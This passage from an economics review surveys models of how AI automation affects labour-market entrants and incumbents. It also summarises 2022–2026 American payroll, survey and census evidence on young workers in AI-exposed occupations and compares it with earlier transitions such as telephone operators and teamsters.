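For the computer era, the model's assumptions are that nobody already at work can switch and that about one worker in 36 retires each year. At that rate, it takes 25 years to replace half the workforce. People who were at work when the technology arrived can expect to see only about half of the eventual shift in employment during their lifetimes. The early generations also consume much less than later ones, who start work when average wages are higher.

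Incumbents in this model miss out on gains but don't become poorer. Its equations imply that real pay rises even in work the technology does not improve, because goods become cheaper. Entrants do best, since they can choose their skills after seeing what employers want. However, no machine in the model takes over beginners' tasks, so the model is more useful for studying where diverted entrants might go than what happens when entry-level jobs disappear.

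Adão and colleagues leave open whether AI will resemble computers or early manufacturing. If AI mainly raises demand for skills that experienced workers already have, such as judging and correcting a draft, those workers could move into the growing occupations at once, and newcomers would lack the advantage their predecessors had after 1980.

### Learning from experts

A beginner may not be able to acquire those skills alone. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which beginners acquire tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that nobody can fully write down, by working beside an expert. They later become as skilled as the expert who taught them.

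Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 beginners (the figures are invented), and each expert needs two beginners to produce anything. The best 50 experts hire all the beginners, because beginners will accept lower pay to learn from them. Software then takes over some of the beginners' tasks, so each expert needs only 1.25 beginners on average. The best 50 now hire about 62 beginners, and the other 38 work for experts ranked 51st to 80th.

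Every beginner still has a job, and output rises. The software outperforms the beginners at the tasks it takes over, and 30 more experts now have the help they need. But more than a third of the beginners learn from someone less skilled than the experts who would otherwise have taught them. When they become experts, they have less to pass on, and the loss grows with each generation.

In Ide's equations, let $n$ be the number of beginners each expert needs, $d$ the number that automation replaces, and $m/h$ the productivity of machines relative to beginners. Let $\theta$, which lies between 0 and 1, measure how far the best experts stand out from the rest. Output $t$ periods after the change, divided by what it would have been without automation, is

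$$\frac{\tilde{Y}_t}{Y_t} = \left(\frac{m}{h}\right)^{d}\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)^{-(1-\theta)}\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)^{\theta t}$$

The first two factors are the immediate gains from better tools and from more experts producing. The third starts at 1 and shrinks every period. The table uses Ide's illustrative values: $n = 1.7$, $d = 0.5$, $m/h = 2$ and $\theta = 0.5$.

| Periods since automation | Output compared with no automation |
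|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | −0.2% |
| 4 | −16% |

Ide's discount rate suggests periods of about ten years, so in this example the gain disappears after about three decades. Later cohorts are still richer than earlier ones, but output grows by 10% a period instead of 30%, so they are poorer than they would have been without the change. Beginners at the time of the change mostly share in the immediate gain, although some miss the chance to work with a leading expert.

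The result would not hold if automation freed enough of the experts' time for them to take on more projects and hire more beginners overall, or if it came with enough new tasks for people. In a separate version of the model, a technology that creates labour-intensive tasks leads the best experts to hire more beginners, and growth speeds up.

For automation to do more harm than good, beginners must also be unable to pay for their training. If they could borrow against future earnings, they would pay leading experts to keep teaching them wherever the training was worth more than the saving from using software instead. Lenders won't finance this because they can't repossess a skill. Beginners can pay only part of the price by accepting lower wages, because wages can't fall below zero. Even if beginners can't pay, automation's early gains outweigh its later losses for anyone who discounts the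 future heavily enough.

Some evidence suggests that beginners learn more when they work beside experienced people. Ide cites a study of a large American company in which younger engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues. But nobody has tracked whether AI is moving beginners to weaker mentors. The only evidence so far is anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

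The model probably exaggerates how long a poor start holds back an individual. Its beginners only ever have one mentor, whereas Canadians who graduated in a recession typically reached employers of normal quality after about five years by changing jobs. The model also leaves out other sources of growth, such as research, and the possibility that AI could teach beginners some of what they now learn from experts.

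### Pay that comes later in a career

Automation can leave beginners worse off even when they are free to borrow. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) presents a model in which people choose between work that needs no experience and a career in which they must do junior tasks before senior ones. ("Immiserizing" means making people poorer.) Automating junior tasks lowers junior pay, because a person can't charge more than the machine costs. It raises senior pay, because each senior worker has more junior output to work with.

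If $\alpha$ is senior work's share of output in such careers and $c$ is the cost of having a machine do one unit of junior work, pay in the long run is

$$w_J = \min(c,\ 1-\alpha), \qquad w_S = \alpha\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{w_J}\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

In the table, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and pay is scaled so that junior and senior pay add up to 100 without automation. The last column gives the career's value to someone just starting it, assuming total interest of 50% between its first and second halves, or about 2% a year for 20 years.

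| Automation of junior tasks | Junior pay | Senior pay | Total | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Saves 5% of the cost | 38 | 62.1 | 100.1 | 79.4 |
| Saves 50% of the cost | 20 | 95.2 | 115.2 | 83.5 |

When automation saves little, a career that needs experience pays almost the same in total, but more of the money comes late. This makes the career worth about 0.8% less to a beginner, so some people who would have narrowly chosen it take other work. They would have produced more over their lives in that career, which is why it paid enough to make up for the wait for higher pay. With fewer people entering, the supply of experienced workers shrinks and long-run output falls. When automation saves a lot, the career becomes more attractive even though junior pay halves.

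In Asriyan and colleagues' model, people who are already senior when the machines arrive do best, because they receive the higher senior pay without having accepted the lower junior pay first. Any policy that prevented the fall in output would make some people worse off, so the choice is between generations. In Ide's model, by contrast, part of the harm comes from a market failure that a better way of financing training could in principle correct. Cheaper or better machines can turn the loss into a gain in Asriyan and colleagues' model, but only postpone the loss in Ide's.

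Asriyan and colleagues applied their model to industrial robots in the United States, starting from 1980, and found that robots were better at junior tasks than at senior ones. With realistic cost savings, robots raised total output, but so many people left the labour force that market output barely grew.

They also found that in industries where automation was concentrated in junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce aged more, and pay rose more steeply with age. The pay finding fits the model better than it fits the theory of obsolescence rents, in which employers must pay beginners extra to enter a threatened occupation. But Huetsch found that the relative pay of workers under 30 also fell where unions protected existing staff, so these patterns could have more than one cause.

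### How fast adoption creates a queue

Adão and colleagues, Ide, and Asriyan and colleagues all assume that anyone who can do other work finds it immediately. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) assumes instead that only a limited number of people can retrain and find new work each year. Its model fixes the share of labour tasks that AI eventually takes over at 35% and varies only how fast this happens.

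On the slower path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and employers displace at most 2.6% of the workforce in a year. On the faster path it takes 4.4 years, and displacement peaks at almost 9% a year. If $U$ people are waiting, the number who complete the move to new work each year is

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho U/Z}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the most that the system can handle and $\rho$, set at 1.26, is the speed when there is no queue. With no queue, a move takes nine or ten months on average. If the number waiting equals one year's capacity, it takes about 17 months, and if it equals three years' capacity, about three years.

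Long waits for retraining lead some people to leave the labour force, for example by retiring or claiming disability benefits. Those who finish retraining enter the same occupations at about the same time, which temporarily lowers pay there and makes waiting less worthwhile. If retraining capacity equals peak displacement on the slower path, the faster path raises the share of displaced workers who leave for good from 8% to 26%. With half that capacity, the share rises from 24% to 45%.

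The 8% is an input that Levy Yeyati took from a January 2024 survey of Americans who had lost jobs, whatever the reason. The exit rates by age were:

| Age | Share who had left the labour force |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | 3.95% |
| 35–54 | 6.41% |
| 55–67 | 18.34% |

These figures exclude people who were still unemployed, and some of those who had left may have returned later. The model uses only the average and does not follow people as they age, so it can't show whether faster adoption would drive out older workers in particular.

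Several other important numbers are assumptions, including the 35% of tasks, the productivity gain from AI, and the share of people leaving the labour force who never return. The most important is the capacity to retrain and re-employ people, which nobody has measured. The main scenario assumes that up to 2.6% of the workforce can be retrained and re-employed each year, which in the United States would be more than 4 million people. The main federal training programme there trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, although it is only one of many routes back to work.

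Employers have little reason to slow down to protect people in the queue. Levy Yeyati estimates that each extra person displaced at the peak of the slower path costs the others in the queue a total of 1.29 years of average earnings. For someone displaced five years later, the total is 0.46 years. On these assumptions, AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2% to justify the faster path's costs. If AI took over 25% of tasks instead of 35%, a gain of 3.8% would be enough.

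This supports the suspicion of Vipond and of Edin and colleagues that slow transitions in the past protected people already in the affected occupations. The model leaves out graduates who have never had a job, since only displaced workers join its queue. In practice, many of these graduates would compete with displaced workers for the same training places and jobs, so a fast transition could harm them too.

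### Why job losses may come before new jobs

New work also takes time to appear. Esposito and Zhang (2026), who both work at the AI company micro1, argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that this delay makes job losses visible first. An established business already has customers and can use AI to serve them with fewer hours of paid work. An entrepreneur who uses AI to start a business has to develop a product and find buyers, often working without a wage, before hiring anyone.

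In their main simulation, AI becomes 50% more efficient and starting a project takes 25% less effort. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% and recover after about three years. If it spreads over seven years, which they think is more realistic, hours fall by at most 0.23% and recover around year seven. In both cases, hours are about 0.3% higher after 15 years.

The recovery depends partly on how people use their higher incomes. If they choose more leisure, hours worked can still be about 0.5% below their old level after 15 years, even though people consume more. A lasting fall in hours is therefore not always a loss.

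The model has no age groups, so it can't show who bears the temporary fall. If everyone shared a fall of 0.23%, beginners would hardly notice. But if beginners supply a tenth of all paid hours and employers make the whole adjustment by hiring fewer of them, beginners' hours would fall by 2.3%, or by 46% in the sudden case. Even a three-year delay could then give a whole cohort a bad start.

For historical evidence, Esposito and Zhang use American records from the computing era, which group firms into "cohorts" by the year they first hired staff. These cohorts still had about 80% of their original employment after five years. By 1998, firms that had started hiring in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers on company payrolls. But the records don't show whether a firm founded in 1985 hired a new graduate or a 50-year-old former typist, so they can't show whether any generation of people recovered.

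The evidence for the early job losses is stronger than the evidence that new firms later made up for them. By 1982, in industries with one standard deviation more exposure to automation, established firms had lost additional jobs equal to 5% of the industry's 1978 employment. By 1998, newer firms in those industries had gained additional jobs equal to about 6%, but the estimate was so imprecise that the gain could be due to chance.

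Official statistics can make the gap look deeper and longer than it is, because they are slow to record the work of founders and freelancers. Esposito and Zhang calculate that if new work takes one to three years on average to appear in the statistics, a true dip of 0.23% would look like 0.6% to 1%, and the recovery could appear almost five years late. They find no link between AI exposure and industry payrolls up to early 2026. Their model predicts this result if the change is gradual, but it would also occur if AI had no effect.

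### What researchers would need to measure

More than one of these models could be right, since they describe different parts of the labour market. The table lists the observable conditions that each model's losses depend on.

| Who loses | What researchers would observe | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Leading employers each take on fewer beginners, who start under less skilled people instead | Ide |
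| Entrants | Junior pay falls by more than the later rise in senior pay is worth to a beginner | Asriyan and colleagues |
| Incumbents, who miss out on gains | Growing occupations involve very different tasks from other work, and few people over 30 move into them | Adão and colleagues |
| Incumbents | Employers displace people faster than they can retrain and find work, and waits lengthen | Levy Yeyati |
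| Workers of all ages, for some years | Established businesses cut paid hours before new activities start hiring | Esposito and Zhang |
| Later cohorts | The best experts keep training fewer beginners, do not take on enough extra projects to make up for it, and gain few new tasks that need people | Ide |
| Later cohorts | Automating junior tasks saves employers little, and fewer people start careers that depend on experience | Asriyan and colleagues |

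## Payroll, survey and census data on young workers since 2022

In economic models, a shortage of openings for beginners can do lasting harm. American payroll records show that employers have already cut back on hiring young people in occupations exposed to AI, but household surveys show no matching jump in unemployment among recent graduates. Census Bureau records suggest that many of these graduates found other work, often for less pay, which would explain the difference. Economists still disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

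### Payroll records by age

ADP runs payrolls for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. For the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the records of ADP clients that they could observe every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The economists divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using GPT-4-based ratings of whether a language model could halve the time each task takes. Software developers and customer service representatives are among the most exposed, and cleaners and manual labourers are among the least.

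Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, while every older age group grew.

The table compares employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, using firms that the economists could observe from 2018. Figures are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column adjusts for the share of workers in each occupation with a degree.

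| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (−25.0 to −10.8) | −9.1 (−19.5 to +1.3) |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (−11.3 to +1.7) | −4.5 (−14.5 to +5.5) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (−7.3 to +4.5) | −1.5 (−11.5 to +8.5) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (−6.0 to +6.2) | +1.3 (−8.1 to +10.7) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (−3.2 to +9.4) | 0.0 (−7.8 to +7.8) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (−6.6 to +4.8) | −2.9 (−9.6 to +3.8) |

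Most people who were 26 to 30 in June 2026 were in their early or mid-twenties when ChatGPT appeared, and many already had jobs. The employment gap between more and less exposed occupations is much smaller for them than for younger workers. This fits a pattern of young people being unable to get jobs rather than losing jobs they had, and the hiring figures fit it too. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop in departures was no smaller where exposure to AI was highest. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs.

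### What the 19% measures

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. The shortfall is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Exposed employment is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as the rest. Of every 1,000 young workers at these firms in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed fifths and 430 in the other three.

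| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 570 | 507 | −63 |
| Less exposed occupations | 430 | 473 | +43 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | −20 |

If exposed employment had also grown by 10%, it would have reached 627 instead of 507. The shortfall of 120 is 19% of 627. But the number of young people in exposed jobs fell by only 63, and the number with any job at these firms fell by only 20.

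The number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell because employers did not hire enough new ones to replace those who turned 26. Nearly everyone who was in that age group in November 2022 had left it by June 2026, whether or not they had kept their job, so none of these figures measures dismissals.

### Why the headline figure changed

Earlier versions of the study gave as their main result a relative decline of 13%, using data to July 2025, and then 16%, using data to September 2025. Those figures came from a model that compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, so that a general hiring freeze at one firm would not look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use the simpler comparison as their main result because it needs no modelling choices. By that measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so the change of method does not explain the rise to 19%.

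The firm-level results have also weakened. Job titles were missing for roughly 30% of the sample, and the economists have since filled in many of the gaps and improved how they match occupations to exposure scores. When they applied the August 2025 sample rules to the new data, the estimated fall for young workers in the most exposed fifth was about 5%, which is less than half the original estimate and could be due to chance. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which summarizes the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern is due to AI.

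### Is AI the cause?

The gap could partly be due to the pandemic, when young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose sharply. Relative to employment in the least exposed occupations, it rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and were complete by November 2022. A return to the pre-pandemic level would not explain the other 17 points, which came afterwards.

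Adjusting for education halves the estimate for the youngest workers, from 18 points to 9. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller number is more accurate. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people gain from a degree, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

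Interest rates and remote work seem to matter less. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the 18 points almost unchanged, and adjusting for remote work reduces them to 15. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job postings, and concluded instead that remote work accounts for much of AI's apparent effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer young hires, so the disagreement seems to come from the difference in data.

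The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in job openings of all kinds. It attributes a smaller but meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly for new graduates.

ADP's clients are also larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a national household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024 and could be due to chance, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data over a similar period. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional services, information and finance. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows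 young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations. Part of that difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Even so, there is good evidence of a large decline in white-collar industries but poor evidence of one across the country as a whole.

A second household survey also points to a modest change. Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that the share of employed 20- to 24-year-olds working in the occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

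Timing is the best argument against blaming AI for the start of the decline. Tucker found that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared, and that their employment was 12% lower ten quarters later. In 2023, however, AI models could solve only 4.4% of the problems on a leading software engineering benchmark. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Employers may have reduced hiring because they expected AI to improve, much as unionised factories cut recruitment ahead of automation, or because they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

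AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline. Models could solve 71.7% of the same benchmark's problems in 2024, and the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it for help with tasks they still do themselves. In occupations with one standard deviation more of the first kind of use, employment growth was about 10% lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, 4% lower among 26- to 30-year-olds and almost the same among people over 40. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, also concludes that AI has reduced demand for work it can do more efficiently than people. AI probably explains little of the first drop in hiring and more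 of the gap's growth since then, but nobody has measured its share.

### Graduates' unemployment in summer 2026

If AI were leaving large numbers of graduates without work, the effect should be clearest in unemployment data for June, July and August, when new graduates look for their first jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied those months using the Current Population Survey, which the government uses to calculate the unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. In earlier years, this group's unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the four previous summers.

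Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks, so they also counted those people. This added nearly two points to the rate but still showed no significant increase in 2026.

This result is compatible with the 19% gap between occupations, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now works in a shop widens that gap without being unemployed. At the ADP firms, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, and some of the missing workers may have found jobs at smaller employers outside the sample.

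Fairlie and Wu's finding is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow deterioration that began earlier, because it compares 2026 with the average of the previous four summers. Suppose AI had added half a percentage point to graduates' unemployment in each year from 2023. By 2026 the total would be 2 points, but the rate would be only 1.25 points above that average, because AI would already have raised unemployment in three of the four earlier summers. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, new graduates' unemployment rose by 1.6 points over three years, to 5.6% in early 2026.

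Young people without degrees are also an imperfect comparison group, because AI may affect them too. In the payroll data, exposed occupations that employ few graduates also lost young workers, and the differences extended to people as old as 30.

### Graduates' first jobs and earnings

*Graduating Into Disruption*, a paper by Census Bureau economists, links graduation records to later employment and earnings, so it can follow people who missed out on AI-exposed jobs into whatever they did instead. It ranks majors by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates usually enter. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, lists computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education among the least.

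Roughly half of the 13% fall in initial earnings for the most exposed tenth of majors came from lower pay within the sectors that hired these graduates, and the rest from a shift towards lower-paying sectors such as retail and restaurants. These figures refer to the employer's sector, so a programmer at a supermarket's head office counts as working in retail. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, describes computer science graduates ringing up groceries and bussing tables. Some probably are, but the figures don't show their occupations. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* reports no sign that young graduates are working in occupations outside their field.

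The Census economists compare the loss to graduating into a large recession. Schwandt and von Wachter's estimate for all American entrants implies that unemployment would have to rise by about 3.4 percentage points to cut initial earnings by 13%. Graduates usually lose less than other entrants in a recession. The estimate for Canadian graduates implies that unemployment would have to rise by about 6.5 points to cause the same loss, so a 13% loss is a very bad start for people with degrees.

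There are some signs of recovery. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, quotes the economists' finding that the gaps narrow with time since graduation. Those who entered work after ChatGPT's release also change jobs more often, as Canadian graduates did while recovering from a recession. But employment and earnings for the most exposed majors had not fully recovered by the end of the data. Hill also notes that this group's earnings had begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not account for the whole 13%.

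Older data give some reason to worry about graduates who start in jobs that don't need a degree. Gioino cites an analysis by the Strada Institute and the Burning Glass Institute in which 52% of graduates were in such jobs within a year of leaving education and 45% were in them a decade later. Those graduates started work before generative AI existed. The Economic Policy Institute reports that the share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly over three years and was higher as recently as 2017.

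The affected group is also small compared with a generation. If a tenth of graduates took the most exposed majors and 40% of the cohort had degrees, the group would be 4% of the cohort. If each of them permanently earned 13% less, the cohort would lose about 0.5% of its lifetime earnings. The true loss would probably be larger, because these graduates would likely have earned more than average, and smaller losses in other exposed majors would add to it. McClure (2026), in *Graduation Disruption*, notes that computing graduates still earn more early in their careers than graduates in most other subjects.

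Gioino reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by 3.6% in autumn 2025 and by 8.4% in spring 2026, about three years after hiring began to fall. When young people avoid a threatened occupation, its workforce can shrink before machines replace any workers, as happened with the teamsters. But this cannot explain much of the early decline, because most graduates of 2023 and 2024 had chosen their subjects before ChatGPT appeared.

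### Pay and experience

Payroll records show little difference in pay between exposed and unexposed occupations, either for young workers in general or for new hires. This is consistent with the 13% fall in graduates' earnings, because a graduate who takes a restaurant job is not counted in average software pay. ADP's figures also cover only base salaries, not bonuses or company shares.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found almost the reverse pattern, with lower pay and no detectable change in employment. In official statistics, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure was associated with a 4.9% fall in wages. In data from online profiles and job adverts, starting wages fell by about 11%. More exposed workers of all kinds, not just beginners, also changed employers less often. If that holds for beginners, it could slow their recovery,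 because most people make up for a bad start by changing jobs. However, the Census economists found more job changes among recent graduates.

J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Dallas Fed, finds that "returns on job experience are increasing in AI-exposed occupations" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He argues that this is because AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks, while experienced workers use it to get more done. The Dallas Express reports that average weekly pay rose by 8.5% in the most exposed industries after autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, and by 16.7% in computer systems design. If AI were simply replacing workers, both pay and employment should fall.

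Some of that increase could occur without anyone getting a raise, because average pay rises when an industry stops hiring beginners. If 10 workers in 100 are beginners who earn 60% as much as everyone else, losing three of them raises the average by about 1.2%. That would explain the extra growth across all the most exposed industries, but not the much larger increase in computer systems design.

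Higher returns to experience would benefit beginners who get hired, since their pay would later rise faster. Those who can't find a first job would lose more, because they would fall further behind their employed peers each year.

The Danish evidence is more reassuring, but it mainly covers people who already have jobs, so it can miss young people who were never hired. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to government records. They found that adopting AI had no effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise. An article in the economics publication ProMarket says this method compares adoption within an occupation and so misses effects on a whole sector or region. It adds that collective bargaining covers about 82% of Danish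 workers and only about 12% of American workers, so Danish wages may be slower to change.

### Speed, breadth and career stage compared with earlier transitions

Young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs has so far fallen no faster than employment did in some earlier declines. The table gives the average yearly rate for several of these declines.

| Group | Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
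| American teamsters | 1910–20 | −1.8% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths, ADP firms | 2022–26 | −3.2% |
| American shoemakers | 1860–70 | −3.4% |
| American teamsters | 1920–30 | −6.6% |
| Young, white, American-born telephone operators | 1930–40 | −9.0% |

The comparison is rough because the figures for shoemakers and teamsters include workers of all ages, and those occupations lost young workers faster than older ones. The change since 2022 also started from zero, whereas trucks and dial telephones were already spreading by the 1920s and 1930s.

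AI stands out more for its breadth. Telephone operators made up about 4% of young, white, American-born working women in 1920, and shoemakers about 2% of American workers in 1860. At ADP firms in 2022, 57% of young workers were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. That overstates the national share, and AI cannot necessarily take over an exposed job. But by June 2026 the fall in exposed jobs equaled about 6% of all young workers at these firms. When a city switched to dial telephones, 1.5% of young working women's jobs disappeared. Young women who would earlier have become operators could become typists instead, a job the new exchanges did not affect. Accounting and journalism, which a programmer might consider today, are also exposed to AI.

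Beginners also bore most of the adjustment in earlier transitions, but usually in occupations that were shrinking overall. Between late 2022 and mid-2026, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations. These occupations still need people, so someone shut out at 22 might enter later, but they would first need to gain experience elsewhere.

The historical comparison could soon be out of date, because AI is improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled human would need for it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and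 the best public models now reach 27 hours on a newer set of tasks.

Employers don't use AI for everything it can do. AT&T's engineers recommended mechanical switches for large cities in 1917, but only 32% of the company's telephones had dials by 1930. Workplace use of AI has spread faster. Dodini and Smith report in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that two-thirds of surveyed Texas firms used it in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier. But a firm counts as a user even if its staff only draft emails with a chatbot, whereas a city that switched to dial service replaced most of its operators' work overnight. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution told Money that even the most disruptive technologies have historically taken time to affect workers on a large scale. The employment figures up to June 2026 therefore mostly reflect weaker models than today's, in firms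 that were still learning to use them.

The payroll, survey and census data cover less than four years, which is too short to show whether losses last for ten. The class of 2023, the first to graduate after ChatGPT appeared, had been at work for about three years by mid-2026 and will not reach its tenth year until 2033. An earlier sign could come in 2028. Canadians who graduated in a recession had typically reached employers of normal quality after about five years, so if the most exposed graduates of 2023 are still in worse jobs in 2028, they will be recovering more slowly than those Canadians did.
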